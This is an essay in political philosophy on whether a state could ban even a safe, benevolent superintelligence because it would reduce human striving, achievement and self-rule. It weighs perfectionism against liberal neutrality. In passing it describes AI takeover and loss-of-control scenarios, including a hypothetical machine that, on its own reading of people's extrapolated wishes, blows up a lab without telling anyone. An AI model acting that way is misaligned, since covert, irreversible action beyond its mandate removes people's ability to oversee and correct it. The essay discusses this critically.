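# Banning superintelligence for the sake of the good life: perfectionism and liberal neutrality

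## The argument for banning a safe superintelligence, and what it assumes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and a growing number of scientists and public figures want governments to stop them. These critics usually argue that such a system might escape human control and could, at worst, kill everyone. Some of them would object even if it were safe, because they think a life in which machines do everything important better than people can would leave people too little to strive for, achieve or decide. Their objection is part of an old dispute in political philosophy about whether a government may forbid something because it makes lives worse when some of the people it governs have a different idea of a good life.

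Sigal Samuel (2025), in *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, an article for Vox, asks whether engineers should build an all-knowing, supremely powerful and deeply good machine if they could. Samuel starts from a story in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages on a legal question and calls on heaven to prove him right, and a heavenly voice does. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. The sages have every reason to think the voice is correct, but they reject its advice because they regard the decision as theirs.

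### "Not yet" and "never"

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence asks for a conditional ban rather than a permanent one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The institute's page has shown 71,390 signatures, while Samuel reported more than 130,000.

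Supporters and commentators use different words for the proposal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025) calls it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included the time limit in his headline, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

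The condition about public buy-in, however, could make a temporary prohibition permanent even if superintelligence were proven safe. American polling suggests that buy-in is missing now, and proof of safety would not necessarily produce it. The public could withhold its consent indefinitely simply because it disliked the life on offer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the strongest supporters of a halt. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence, on the present course, will very probably kill all humans. Yet in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to the book, they write, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday." In a companion piece, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say they would consider it a "great tragedy" if humanity never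 created smarter-than-human minds.

Yudkowsky told Samuel that he hopes for what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine works out what every living person would want if they had all the machine's information, and then acts on the result. Under this scheme, if a majority would, with that information, want a certain laboratory in North Korea blown up, the machine should blow it up, perhaps without telling anyone. So a person can demand a stop today and still hope for a very thorough handover, a deliberate transfer of the direction of society from humans to AI.

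Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, is harder to classify. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues mainly that superintelligence is dangerous, but he also finds the best case unappealing. In that case, machines would think, plan, decide and create on people's behalf, and "We would be spoiled, but spoiled children." He told Samuel that even a person who does not worry about existential risk (extinction or equally permanent ruin) should see an "existentialist risk", a threat to people's identity as makers of meaning. But his policy is still "not yet" rather than "never", because he writes that humanity can choose to go further if it has strong safety guarantees and has discussed the matter globally.

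Others come closer to "never". The philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about choices in which no option is best, told Samuel that people become who they are by making such choices. If machines made most of them, she said, human skills and sensitivity to value would atrophy. Joe Edelman, who co-leads the Meaning Alignment Institute, thinks an AI that figured everything out for people would deprive them of the meaning of life. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so even a god-like intelligence could not decide for people what they want. Rowson (2026), in *AGI: The tragic irony and the wrong priority*, argues that humanity has picked the wrong goal for AI, apart from the risk. None of these remarks is a proposal for a permanent law, and turning them into one would require an argument about what the state may do.

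### Why the argument assumes safety

A ban on superintelligence is easy to defend if superintelligence is dangerous. Almost any political theory lets a government stop a resident from storing explosives in a block of flats, and the case for banning a machine that might kill everyone is similar but much stronger. That ban would not need the further reason that the machine would make life too easy. To test whether concern for the good life could justify a ban by itself, the argument assumes a benevolent superintelligence, one that is safe and acts for people's good.

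The assumption is generous. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", it would make no difference. But the assumption also describes the situation the Statement's signatories would face if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because the public would still have to decide whether it wanted superintelligence.

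In this argument, a "safe" superintelligence must mean only one that does not kill, injure, impoverish or deceive people, and that acts for their good. This leaves open whether people still govern themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation might fail, includes an outcome in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation goes. If "safe" also excluded that outcome, a machine that ran everything kindly and irrevocably would be unsafe by definition. Assuming safety would then mean assuming that people still governed themselves, which would rule out one of the good-life argument's main complaints in advance.

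The same paper distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, measured from 0 to 1, from the probability that they keep their influence or get it back. A country that lets AI run its hospitals but could reverse the decision next year has given up far less than a country that could not reverse it, even if the hospitals work identically in both.

### The argument in four steps

With safety granted, the case for a ban goes as follows.

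1. Life under a benevolent superintelligence would contain less striving, achievement and self-rule.
2. Striving, achievement and self-rule are central to a good life, whether or not a person wants them.
3. The state may prohibit something because it makes lives worse.
4. So the state may prohibit superintelligence.

Achievement here means succeeding at something difficult through one's own competent effort. Self-rule means deciding one's own course, as an individual or as a people.

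The first step is a prediction, and Aguirre describes how it could come true without any malice from the machine. A chief executive's rivals use AI aides that make faster and better decisions, so the chief executive has to use one too. The aide's advice is consistently good, so there is less and less reason to overrule it, and nobody in the company can follow how it reaches its results. Eventually the human's job is just to click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre counts this among the more positive versions of losing control, since people give the decisions away because the system is so useful.

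The second step depends on the words "whether or not a person wants them". Without them, the argument would show only that people who care about striving have a reason to avoid the machine, not that there is a reason to deny it to everyone else. The third step concerns the authority of the state, and it does not follow from the second. A person can believe that a life of effort is better than a life of ease, and raise children accordingly, while thinking that the state has no authority to impose that belief.

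### Terms from political philosophy

Perfectionism is the view that some ways of life are objectively better than others and that the state may promote them for that reason. Steven Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) that, for a perfectionist, a good activity is not good because people want or enjoy it. A city council acts on perfectionist grounds if it funds opera because it considers opera among the finest things human beings do, even though most residents would rather have a new football ground. Moderate perfectionists would let the state encourage good lives through subsidies or schooling, but not compel anyone to lead one.

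Liberal neutrality is the view that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another, a conception of the good being a person's view of what makes a life worth living. A neutral council might still pay for the opera house if it expected the tourists to cover the cost. It could not do so on the ground that opera lovers lead better lives than football fans. (Neutralists disagree among themselves about the exact test.)

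Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) defines paternalism as interference with a person, against their will, on the claim that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. His examples include drug laws. A ban on gambling is also paternalistic if it aims to save gamblers from their own losses.

Paternalism and perfectionism overlap but are not the same. A gambling ban justified by the misery of debt, which gamblers themselves dread, is paternalist without necessarily being perfectionist. The opera grant is perfectionist but hardly interferes with anyone. Wall also describes a perfectionism that values great art and science apart from any benefit to the people who make or enjoy them. A government could ban superintelligence on those grounds, to keep human science going, without claiming that the ban would improve any scientist's life.

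In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the only purpose that justifies using power over people against their will is to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Under this harm principle, the police may close a casino that cheats its customers, but not one whose adult customers knowingly lose their own money. The principle does not require neutrality about the good life. Mill defended it partly because, as Wall notes, he thought individuality was an essential part of a good human life.

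### Which step each opponent denies

Optimists about technology deny the first step. People still play chess, though machines have long been better at it, and a benevolent machine might hold back on purpose. Edelman would train AI to say "I don't know" when people face a choice with no best option. Chang expects that an AI trained this way would regularly fall silent and hand the choice back, which she welcomes. This reply supports striving and achievement more than self-rule, because the machine would still decide how much room to leave people. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that super-capable AIs with virtues of their own might allow humans to flourish, perhaps within domains suited to human abilities, but that humans would not fully control whether they went on flourishing.

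The second step is also disputed. Hedonists, who measure a life by its pleasantness, see no loss in a pleasant life without effort. Those who think a good life consists in getting what one wants see a loss only for people who want to strive. A narrower objection, which philosophers call the endorsement constraint, is that nothing improves a person's life unless that person affirms its value. Wall reports the reply that this constraint is an objection to pushing people into activities they do not value, but a much weaker objection to closing off worthless ones. A ban on superintelligence would close off an option without forcing anyone into a particular activity, but superintelligence is much harder to call worthless than a casino is.

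Most philosophical objections are to the third step. Neutralists can grant, for the sake of argument, that striving is better than ease, and still deny that the state may act on this while reasonable citizens dispute it. Libertarians and followers of Mill object to the coercion, arguing that people who build or use a safe machine harm no one. Moderate perfectionists agree that the state may take sides about the good life, and would have it fund orchestras and human-run laboratories, but they object to prohibition. A defender of a ban therefore has to persuade many perfectionists as well as neutral liberals. One way to avoid these objections is to defend the ban solely as a way to protect collective self-rule, without appealing to the good life. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) relies on similar grounds when it proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes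 relative to people.

A critic could also accept the first three steps and resist the fourth. The premises establish that lives would lose something central, but not that lives would be worse on the whole, and the third step only permits bans on things that make lives worse. The argument needs a further premise, that the losses outweigh the gains, and the gains could be very large. Aguirre lists cures for many or all diseases and the reversal of ageing among proponents' hopes, and he concedes that both are hard to argue against.

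The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Hardin quotes, answers that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary" because controllable AI tools can deliver the benefits more reliably and more safely. That answer depends partly on superintelligence being dangerous, but the good-life argument assumes it is safe. The tools would then have to match what a safe superintelligence could do, and about as soon. Any cure that the ban delayed or prevented would count against the ban.

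## The perfectionist case: striving, achievement and autonomy as parts of a good life

If a ban on superintelligence would delay cures, its defenders need a substantial reason to accept that delay. They have to explain why it is good for a person to do difficult things and run their own life, even if that person would happily give up both, and not just why superintelligence would leave people with less to do.

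Perfectionists explain this in two ways, which Wall distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some start from human nature. Thomas Hurka, whose *Perfectionism* (1993) revived an idea of Aristotle's, holds that a good life develops the capacities central to being human. For Hurka these are the powers of the body and the power to reason about what is true and what to do. Someone who spends sixty years idle leaves most of these capacities unused, however much they enjoy it. Other perfectionists list goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement without relying on a theory of human nature.

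Hurka has to explain why reasoning is central to human nature and quarrelling is not, and the list-makers have to explain why something belongs on their list. The choice between the two approaches affects what a superintelligence could take away. On Hurka's view, people would keep their capacities but lose some occasions for using them, so they could look for others. If achievement is a good in its own right, the worry is that too little of it might be left, and to judge that we need to know what an achievement is.

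### What makes something an achievement

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a process that ends in a product. An acorn growing into an oak also fits that description, so Bradford adds two conditions, one of which is that the process must be difficult for the person who goes through it. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most adults, but it is for a man with one arm. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the top by helicopter hardly is.

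The person must also bring about the product competently. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) gives the example of a lottery winner. The winner bought the ticket, and winning was exceptionally hard, but the winner's skill did not bring it about. Bradford does count the development of penicillin as an achievement, despite the good luck behind it, because the process involved enough competence for the scientists to deserve the credit. Competence here means roughly that people know what they are doing, a phrase of Bradford's quoted in Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*. Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* reports a stricter definition, which requires the person to have enough justified true beliefs about the achievement, but Karlan prefers to look at the person's abilities.

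An achievement can be valuable even when its product is not. Nobody benefits from a marathon runner crossing the finish line, for example. Bradford therefore locates the value in the process. Difficult activity makes heavy use of the will, a human capacity that earlier perfectionists had overlooked, and doing it competently also exercises reason. A valuable product makes the achievement more valuable, but *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford, 2012) argues that even the value of a cure for cancer does not account for the whole value of finding it.

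To test that example, suppose a researcher who has studied one kind of tumour for twenty years asks a superintelligence for a cure. An hour later it sends her the structure of a molecule, instructions for making it and a design for the trial, and the drug works. There was a process and a very valuable product, but the process was not difficult for her. As in the helicopter case, she had little to do, since she only typed a request and waited. She also fails the competence condition, because she had no idea how the machine reached the result, and a person with no medical training could have sent the same request. Unlike the lottery winner, she did not depend on luck, since the machine would have found the cure whenever she asked. Her twenty years of work were difficult and competent, but they did not produce the cure.

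In some variations of the story, she does achieve something. If she then spends three years working out why the molecule works, her achievement is an explanation, not a cure. If she chose the target and caught an error in the first candidate, she has a share in the discovery. That share may be large with today's tools, but a superintelligence would probably have done every step faster and better without her. She could also refuse its help and search for the cure herself, which would restore the difficulty, but her patients would die in the meantime. Bradford's account doesn't imply that she should do this, because obligations to other people often outweigh the value of doing something difficult oneself.

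The machine may not gain the achievement she has lost. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, achieves anything when it wins, because winning is easy for it and it probably does not act for reasons. A superintelligence might well act for reasons, but if it found the cure easily, the cure would be nobody's achievement by Bradford's conditions.

Perfectionists who value great science for its own sake might accept or even welcome a machine that produced far more of it. To support a ban, a perfectionist has to care that human beings do the science.

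### Being outdone and being replaced

Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even as number one he would not be at the top. Karlan concludes that Lee had lost rather little of value. People don't think less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster than he is. Being the greatest player of all time may have some value, but most of the value lies in the games themselves.

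Whether that comparison settles the matter depends partly on what difficulty is. Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* measures it by how hard others would have to work to compete, rather than by how hard the achiever worked. If the "others" include a superintelligence, then once one existed, almost nothing a human did would be difficult, and achievement would vanish even for people who had no contact with it. If they include only human beings, Lee's victories keep their value. The second reading is more natural, because sprinters race against other sprinters. An account of achievement can also give difficulty less weight. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford's view relies too heavily on the will, and counts as an achievement any activity that fully exercises one or more of a range of human capacities. On this view, a gifted composer's work would be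 no less of an achievement for having come easily.

A Go player like Lee can still play Go when a machine can beat him, but the researcher no longer finds cures. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this sort of loss an achievement gap. They write about work, and they find gaps even where people keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route still does the walking and lifting, but a person used to do the planning too. People who direct the machines fare better, though even AlphaGo's designers did not come up with its winning moves.

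Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this argument conflates a weak claim with a strong one. Automation may well open achievement gaps in particular jobs, but it does not follow that workers lose achievements on balance, because automation can also give them new ones. Where workers end up taking orders from a machine, Scripter thinks the real loss is autonomy.

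The reply that workers can exchange one achievement for another is a good one for today's offices and warehouses. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because workers would need another demanding task to move to, and the machine would do nearly all the intellectual ones better. Employers might keep people on because customers like things made by humans, in which case the work would still matter to somebody. They might also do it out of kindness, but then the employees would presumably notice that their work wasn't needed.

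### Autonomy and its three conditions

A person can be autonomous, or in charge of their own life, while achieving very little. Joseph Raz gives the most influential perfectionist account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes it as personal self-rule, and an autonomous person as part-author of their life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* sets out Raz's three conditions for such a life: the mental capacity for it, enough significant options to choose from, and independence, or freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

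Even a benevolent superintelligence that damaged no one's mind could threaten the first condition, because people would stop using their minds for anything important. In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, Ruth Chang warns that people will lose, through atrophy, the skill of committing to one option when there is no common scale on which either is better. For example, a woman who wants to become a nun and also wants to become a mother cannot look up the answer, so she must commit herself to one of them.

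Joe Edelman's objection, that people are on Earth to figure things out for themselves, would still apply even if everyone kept their skills. School exercises in hard choices might satisfy Chang, but they would not satisfy Edelman, because no real decision would depend on them. Neither offered evidence, though experience could refute Chang's prediction. Edelman's objection is a view about what gives life meaning, and many contented people would reject it.

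The philosopher Avigail Ferdman, who writes about technology and human flourishing, argues that people develop capacities in environments that call for them, and that an environment can discourage a capacity without forbidding anyone to use it. In a town where nobody needs to find their way around, few people become good at it. If Ferdman is right, advising individuals to keep in practice will not help much.

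The second condition, options, is harder to assess because a benevolent superintelligence would add many of them. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses a test suggested by Raz, which requires that people have options to exercise the capacities they have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving about, using their senses and imagination, feeling affection and occupying their minds. Life with a benevolent superintelligence could easily pass this test. Wall thinks the test is too lenient because the Old Order Amish also pass it, and he does not consider their way of life autonomous.

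Wall adds that more options are not always better. Some are so enticing that people take them against their own settled plans, as sailors did when they heard the sirens. An all-purpose helper that is always right could be such an option. Suppose a woman wanted to write her own novel but had the machine write it when she reached the first difficult chapter. The added option would have left her with less control.

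A person also needs some options because of the life they have already built. Wall calls these vital options, and his example is a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If the market drives family farms out of business, the man can still choose among many jobs, but he cannot carry on with the life he chose. The cancer researcher is in the same position. Wall therefore thinks that a society that cares about autonomy has to be somewhat conservative about rapid change.

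The argument from vital options supports a slow introduction of superintelligence better than a permanent ban. The farmer needs the farm because he has worked on it for thirty years, but his grandchildren would not lose a life they had chosen if they grew up without farms. A ban would also take a vital option from the engineers who have spent their careers trying to build superintelligence.

The effect on independence, the third condition, depends on what the superintelligence does. One that only answered questions would leave independence largely intact, but one that carried out what people would want if they knew more, as Yudkowsky hopes, would not, even if it never threatened or deceived anybody. Using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, Wall imagines someone who always gets what they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it, but never does the choosing. Such a person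 might be entirely satisfied, but Wall thinks their life would still lack something because they would have no control over its shape.

A superintelligence could avoid this by holding back. The philosopher John Hick thought that God keeps a distance from human affairs so that people can develop agency and character, and Samuel suggests that an AI might do the same. But it would have to really leave decisions to people. Wall also describes a person who deliberates carefully among what seem to be several options and happens to pick the only one available. If a superintelligence let people decide only when it expected them to decide correctly, everyone would be in that position without knowing it.

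The threat to autonomy comes mostly from handing decisions over to the machine, and much less from its intelligence. A society could build a superintelligence, consult it about chemistry, and keep it out of government and private decisions. It is uncertain whether people would stick to this arrangement for long, since they would have to keep ignoring advice that was nearly always right. The argument for a ban starts from the prediction that superintelligence would reduce striving and self-rule, and this uncertainty weakens that prediction.

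### Could games take the place of work?

The most direct challenge to that prediction comes from philosophers who think people could strive perfectly well at things nobody needs. Danaher defends this view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks people should welcome the end of work, and he prefers a future built around games and other freely chosen pursuits to one in which humans merge with machines to keep up with them. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, agree to hit the ball with clubs when they could carry it to the hole and drop it in.

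Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a more extreme case, a "solved world" in which technology can do every useful thing better than people can. People there would lose practical reasons for effort as well as paid work. They would not need to exercise for their health if a pill had the same effect, or study in order to know things. Bostrom's answer includes artificial purposes, which are goals people adopt in order to have something to pursue. Such a goal can include doing the task oneself, so if a woman aims to swim across a lake under her own power, no machine can achieve that for her.

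Bradford's theory supports these optimists more than the people who want a ban. Bradford's standard examples of achievement include climbing Everest and running marathons, both difficulties that people choose. Bradford also points out that hobbyists bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better, which suggests that they value the difficulty for its own sake. Hurka has also defended difficult games but, according to Karlan, as a diversion best left until people have dealt with more pressing problems. That reservation would no longer apply once a benevolent superintelligence had dealt with those problems.

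The perfectionist can reply that invented difficulty lacks stakes. If the swimmer gives up halfway, the machine lifts her out and no harm is done. But when only people could find vaccines, children would have died if a researcher had given up on one. Other people were relying on her, so her work was more than a test of her own powers. Bradford's theory can account for this, because it gives extra value to achievements with valuable products. If two people worked equally hard and equally well, one at a cure and the other at a puzzle whose answer the machine already has, the first would have achieved more.

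The point is fair, but it supports less than the perfectionist wants, because high stakes are not good in themselves. Raz describes a woman on an island whom a carnivorous animal hunts day and night. Every decision she makes matters enormously, but she has no life of her own because she can think only about survival. He also describes a man who has fallen into a pit, who has enough food but can decide only such things as when to eat. The perfectionist expects life after superintelligence to resemble the man's. But many people already live much like the woman, and a benevolent superintelligence would free them.

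People would also still have plenty of serious things to do besides playing games. Bradford counts raising a family and sustaining a relationship as achievements because both are difficult. A father could let the machine comfort his child every night, but then he would not have done it himself, and the child might care about that. The achievements most clearly at risk are intellectual ones that other people need, such as discovering a cure, designing a bridge or proving a theorem that engineers will use. These matter greatly to the people who pursue them, and perhaps to everyone who takes pride in what people have done. But most people have never achieved anything of this kind, and many of them have had good lives.

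### From a good life to a ban

Even if superintelligence would make human life poorer in ways that count, many perfectionists would not support a ban. Raz thinks the state should promote good lives, but he also thinks that coercion invades autonomy, which a perfectionist state ought to protect. His objection is partly practical, since prison takes away nearly all of a person's options, good and bad, and lesser penalties are also indiscriminate. He therefore keeps a version of Mill's harm principle that forbids coercion aimed at immorality alone but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* notes, sometimes allows the state to prevent people from harming themselves.

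Hurka, too, considers coercion a clumsy way to promote the good life. The law can make children attend a piano lesson but not love music, and much of what perfectionists value has to come from the person. Joseph Chan, who first proposed moderate perfectionism as a distinct political principle, would limit the state to noncoercive means. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (Mang, 2013) reports Chan's view and defends a version of it. In this version, the state may act on judgments about the good life that nearly everyone accepts, for example that practical wisdom and human relationships make lives better. It may spend tax money on these goods, but Mang leaves out direct compulsion, even compulsory schooling.

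Chan's position would rule out a ban even if it were not coercive. He avoids ranking the goods of life against one another because people disagree about the rankings. Almost everyone agrees that achievement and health are good, but a ban on superintelligence would require the state to decide that a certain amount of achievement is worth a certain amount of illness. Collis Tahzib's public perfectionism, which relies on ideals that reasonable citizens could share, is a more ambitious attempt to deal with disagreement about rankings.

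But Raz's objection to coercion is weaker here than in the cases he had in mind. A law against private drug use threatens millions of people with prison for what they do at home. A ban on developing superintelligence would apply directly to a few companies and laboratories, and a government could enforce much of it with fines and controls on computing hardware. The ban would not force anyone to strive, and most people would never deal with an inspector. Wall even argues that a wrongful restriction by a large and impersonal state is hardly worse for people's range of options than a natural obstacle.

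But everybody else would lose access to what the machine could have given them, and that loss is hard to dismiss on Raz's theory. He holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, so the state takes nothing of value from people when it closes off a worthless option. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong and that even bad options can matter to an autonomous life. The dispute hardly affects the case of superintelligence, because a machine that cures diseases is not a bad option on any reasonable view.

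The defender of a ban has to argue instead that one set of good options would destroy another. The usual answer to people who dislike a technology, that they need not use it, works for the novelist, who can turn the machine off, but not for the researcher. She wants to discover something that people are waiting to know, and even if she never consults the machine, she cannot do that in a society where everyone else can get the answer by asking it. As Wall notes, most people form their plans from what the practices of their society offer. If those practices change, individuals cannot preserve the old options by abstaining.

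To justify prohibition, a perfectionist most needs to add this claim about a shared social setting. The claim presents a ban as a way to protect an environment that nobody can protect alone, rather than as an attempt to save people from their own bad choices. Raz could take such a ban seriously, since he thinks the state has a duty to maintain the social conditions of autonomy.

The claim also applies to many inventions that few people would want to ban. Tractors ended the working lives of ploughmen, and no ploughman could prevent this by refusing to drive one. Wall notes that an interest in keeping an option is not yet a claim on other people to preserve it. The ploughman has the interest, but whether he has the claim depends on what everyone else would give up. A perfectionist could answer that superintelligence differs in scale. The ploughman's children became mechanics and teachers, whereas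 a superintelligence would outdo people in nearly every intellectual occupation at once and leave them no comparable work to move to. This difference is serious, but it justifies a ban only if it outweighs what people would gain from superintelligence, and if subsidies or protected areas of human work could not preserve such work with less sacrifice.

### Weighing achievement against longer lives

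Besides longer and healthier lives, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions enough material abundance to give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. How much such gains count against the loss of achievement depends on which of two forms of perfectionism one accepts. John Rawls distinguishes them in section 50 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the strict form, society should arrange its institutions to maximise human excellence in art, science and culture, and nothing else counts. In the form Rawls calls moderate, excellence is one consideration among several, and people have to balance it against the rest. Chan uses "moderate" for a perfectionism that restricts the means of promoting excellence, whereas Rawls's moderate perfectionist gives excellence limited weight and might still coerce people for its sake.

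Strict perfectionism could justify a ban, but only by accepting conclusions that almost nobody accepts. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and a ban delays its cure by ten years but lets a hundred thousand researchers keep looking for it themselves. Ten million people die, a hundred for every researcher who keeps the chance to find the cure, and most of those researchers will not find it. A perfectionist who cared only about the greatest achievements might think this worthwhile. Rawls points out that such reasoning, by giving excellence very great weight, can lead to the claim that the Greeks' achievements in philosophy and art justified slavery, assuming those achievements depended on it.

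Even a strict perfectionist might hesitate to support a ban, because early death prevents achievement. On Hurka's view, the aim is the greatest development of all human beings at all times, and a child who dies of leukaemia at six develops very little. Sixty more years of ordinary life would contain many achievements in Bradford's sense, such as learning to drive, raising a family or baking a soufflé. So the cures that superintelligence might bring would promote achievement as well as health.

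The best argument for giving achievement special weight comes from Derek Parfit, who was writing about a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit suggests that a change can be for the worse, even if it brings great net benefits, when one of the best things in life is lost. If human discovery is one of those things, then no number of extra years would make up for its disappearance. But the suggestion is hard to accept in that form, because it would make the best things infinitely more valuable than things nearly as good, and a Picasso is not infinitely better than a Braque. If the extra weight is finite, the perfectionist has to say how large it is, and in the example it would have to make one researcher's chance of a discovery worth more than a hundred lives.

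It is also unattractive to leave a disease uncured so that people can have the satisfaction of curing it. A perfectionist need not want anyone to be ill, but a ban meant to keep human research important also prolongs the illnesses that make it important, and patients are entitled to ask why their lives should serve that purpose.

For these reasons autonomy is a better ground for a ban than achievement. Losing useful intellectual achievement would mainly affect a fairly privileged minority. Karlan observes that great achievements often take a lot of money and other resources, so they are already easier for the well-off. If a society gave up running its own affairs, the decision would affect everyone in it, and their descendants too if it could not be reversed. A perfectionist who is moderate in Rawls's sense could reasonably think that preventing this is worth giving up many years of medical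 progress. But that perfectionist would have most reason to forbid the handover of control, and would need a further argument to forbid superintelligence itself, perhaps that building it would lead to the handover.

If weaker AI tools could deliver most of the cures, as Harari expects, far fewer people would die because of a ban. But those tools would also find cures that human researchers had hoped to find, so the ban would protect less human achievement.

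## The neutrality objection: what a liberal state may give as its reason

A neutralist can accept nearly all of the perfectionist case and still oppose the ban. Neutralists believe that a government whose citizens disagree about the good life may not give one side's view of it as a reason for forbidding something.

Since this objection is about the reason, the same ban could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on why the legislature passed it. Suppose a parliament is considering a statute with a single clause, under which nobody may build or operate a superintelligence. Members have proposed five preambles:

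- Safety: a superintelligence may kill us.
- Power: it would concentrate power in the hands of its owners.
- Authority: it would rule people who never authorised it to.
- Excellence: it would make lives idle and less excellent.
- Religion: making minds belongs to God.

If superintelligence would be benevolent, the safety preamble is false. It is still useful for comparison, because a false reason can be the kind a liberal state may give. The power preamble is also doubtful, because a benevolent machine might refuse to help its owners dominate anyone. The good-life argument appears only in the excellence preamble.

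### Testing the reason

Most neutralists apply their principle to a law's justification. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten says that a state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. The safety and power preambles pass this test because people who want very different lives all need to stay alive and have reason to fear an owner with too much power. The authority preamble passes if people have a right to authorise whoever governs them, whether or not governing themselves makes their lives better. The excellence and religion preambles fail because they rely on judgments about which conception of the good is valuable.

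Whether a ban is neutral depends on what counts as a law's justification. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, distinguishes the reasons that officials state in public from the good neutral reasons that they could have stated. If only the available reasons count, the preamble is irrelevant. If superintelligence were dangerous, even a ban that parliament passed for religious reasons would be neutral, because a sound safety reason for it would exist. If superintelligence were benevolent, that reason would disappear, and the ban would need support from the reason given in the power or authority preamble.

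An official can also give only neutral reasons in public while meaning to promote a particular conception of the good, as Mang (2015) points out in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*. Many neutralists therefore also demand neutrality of aim. They would object to a member of parliament who thinks idleness shameful and backs the safety preamble because it will get more votes. A whole parliament's intention is hard to establish, but the philosopher Matthew Kramer, whom Tahzib discusses, would look at the wording of the law, officials' public statements and the circumstances rather than at anyone's private thoughts. If parliament kept the ban after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe, people could reasonably suspect that safety had never been the only reason.

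### Why most neutralists ignore effects

Under neutrality of effect, a law must not make any conception of the good harder to pursue than its rivals. All five versions of the bill fail this test, because whatever the preamble, the ban would frustrate people who want a life of leisure while machines do the thinking, and help people who want to find cures that others need. But parliament would also fail the test by rejecting the bill, since the arrival of superintelligence would frustrate the people who want to find cures.

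Most neutralists have given up this test for similar reasons. John Rawls, the most influential of them, called it impracticable because whatever a state does will affect which views of life gain followers. Even basic liberal policies fail the test. Patten notes that freedom makes it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to keep their members, and that a fair distribution of income is hard on people with expensive tastes. DeVries (2020) also argues that states cannot simply avoid giving some conceptions of the good an advantage over others.

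It is also unclear which baseline to measure the effects from. Tahzib imagines a Britain that is 60 per cent Christian, 25 per cent atheist, 5 per cent Muslim and 2 per cent Hindu. If the baseline were equality, the state would apparently have to make these groups equal in size. If it were the existing shares, the state would protect the results of any past discrimination. The verdict on banning superintelligence also depends on the baseline. A ban changes rather little compared with life today, while permission changes nearly everything, but a ban takes away something enormous if the baseline is a world that already has superintelligence.

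Yet ignoring effects completely would be odd. Kramer gives the example of a state that makes Buddhism its official religion because this will make citizens more peaceable and public-spirited. Few people would call that policy neutral, even though the reason for it is. A government could similarly ban superintelligence on the ground that busy people riot less. The ban would then pass the test of justification while favouring the same way of life as the excellence preamble.

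### Patten's test of equal treatment

Patten's test, which he calls neutrality of treatment, looks at how much a state helps or hinders rival conceptions of the good. A state passes if its policies accommodate them equally. In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a proper game. The authority has still treated them equally, because they have the same permission as everyone else. A state that taxed the goods needed for one way of life at 15 per cent and those needed for its rival at 25 per cent would treat the two unequally, even if neither lost a follower.

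Permission to build superintelligence does well on this test. Everyone would have the same right to use the machine or avoid it. The researcher who wants to cure cancer herself would be in the cricketers' position, because she could still look for a cure but nobody would need her to find one. Her loss would be serious, but the rule would treat her the same as everyone else. A ban, however, would take away something that some ways of life depend on and others can do without.

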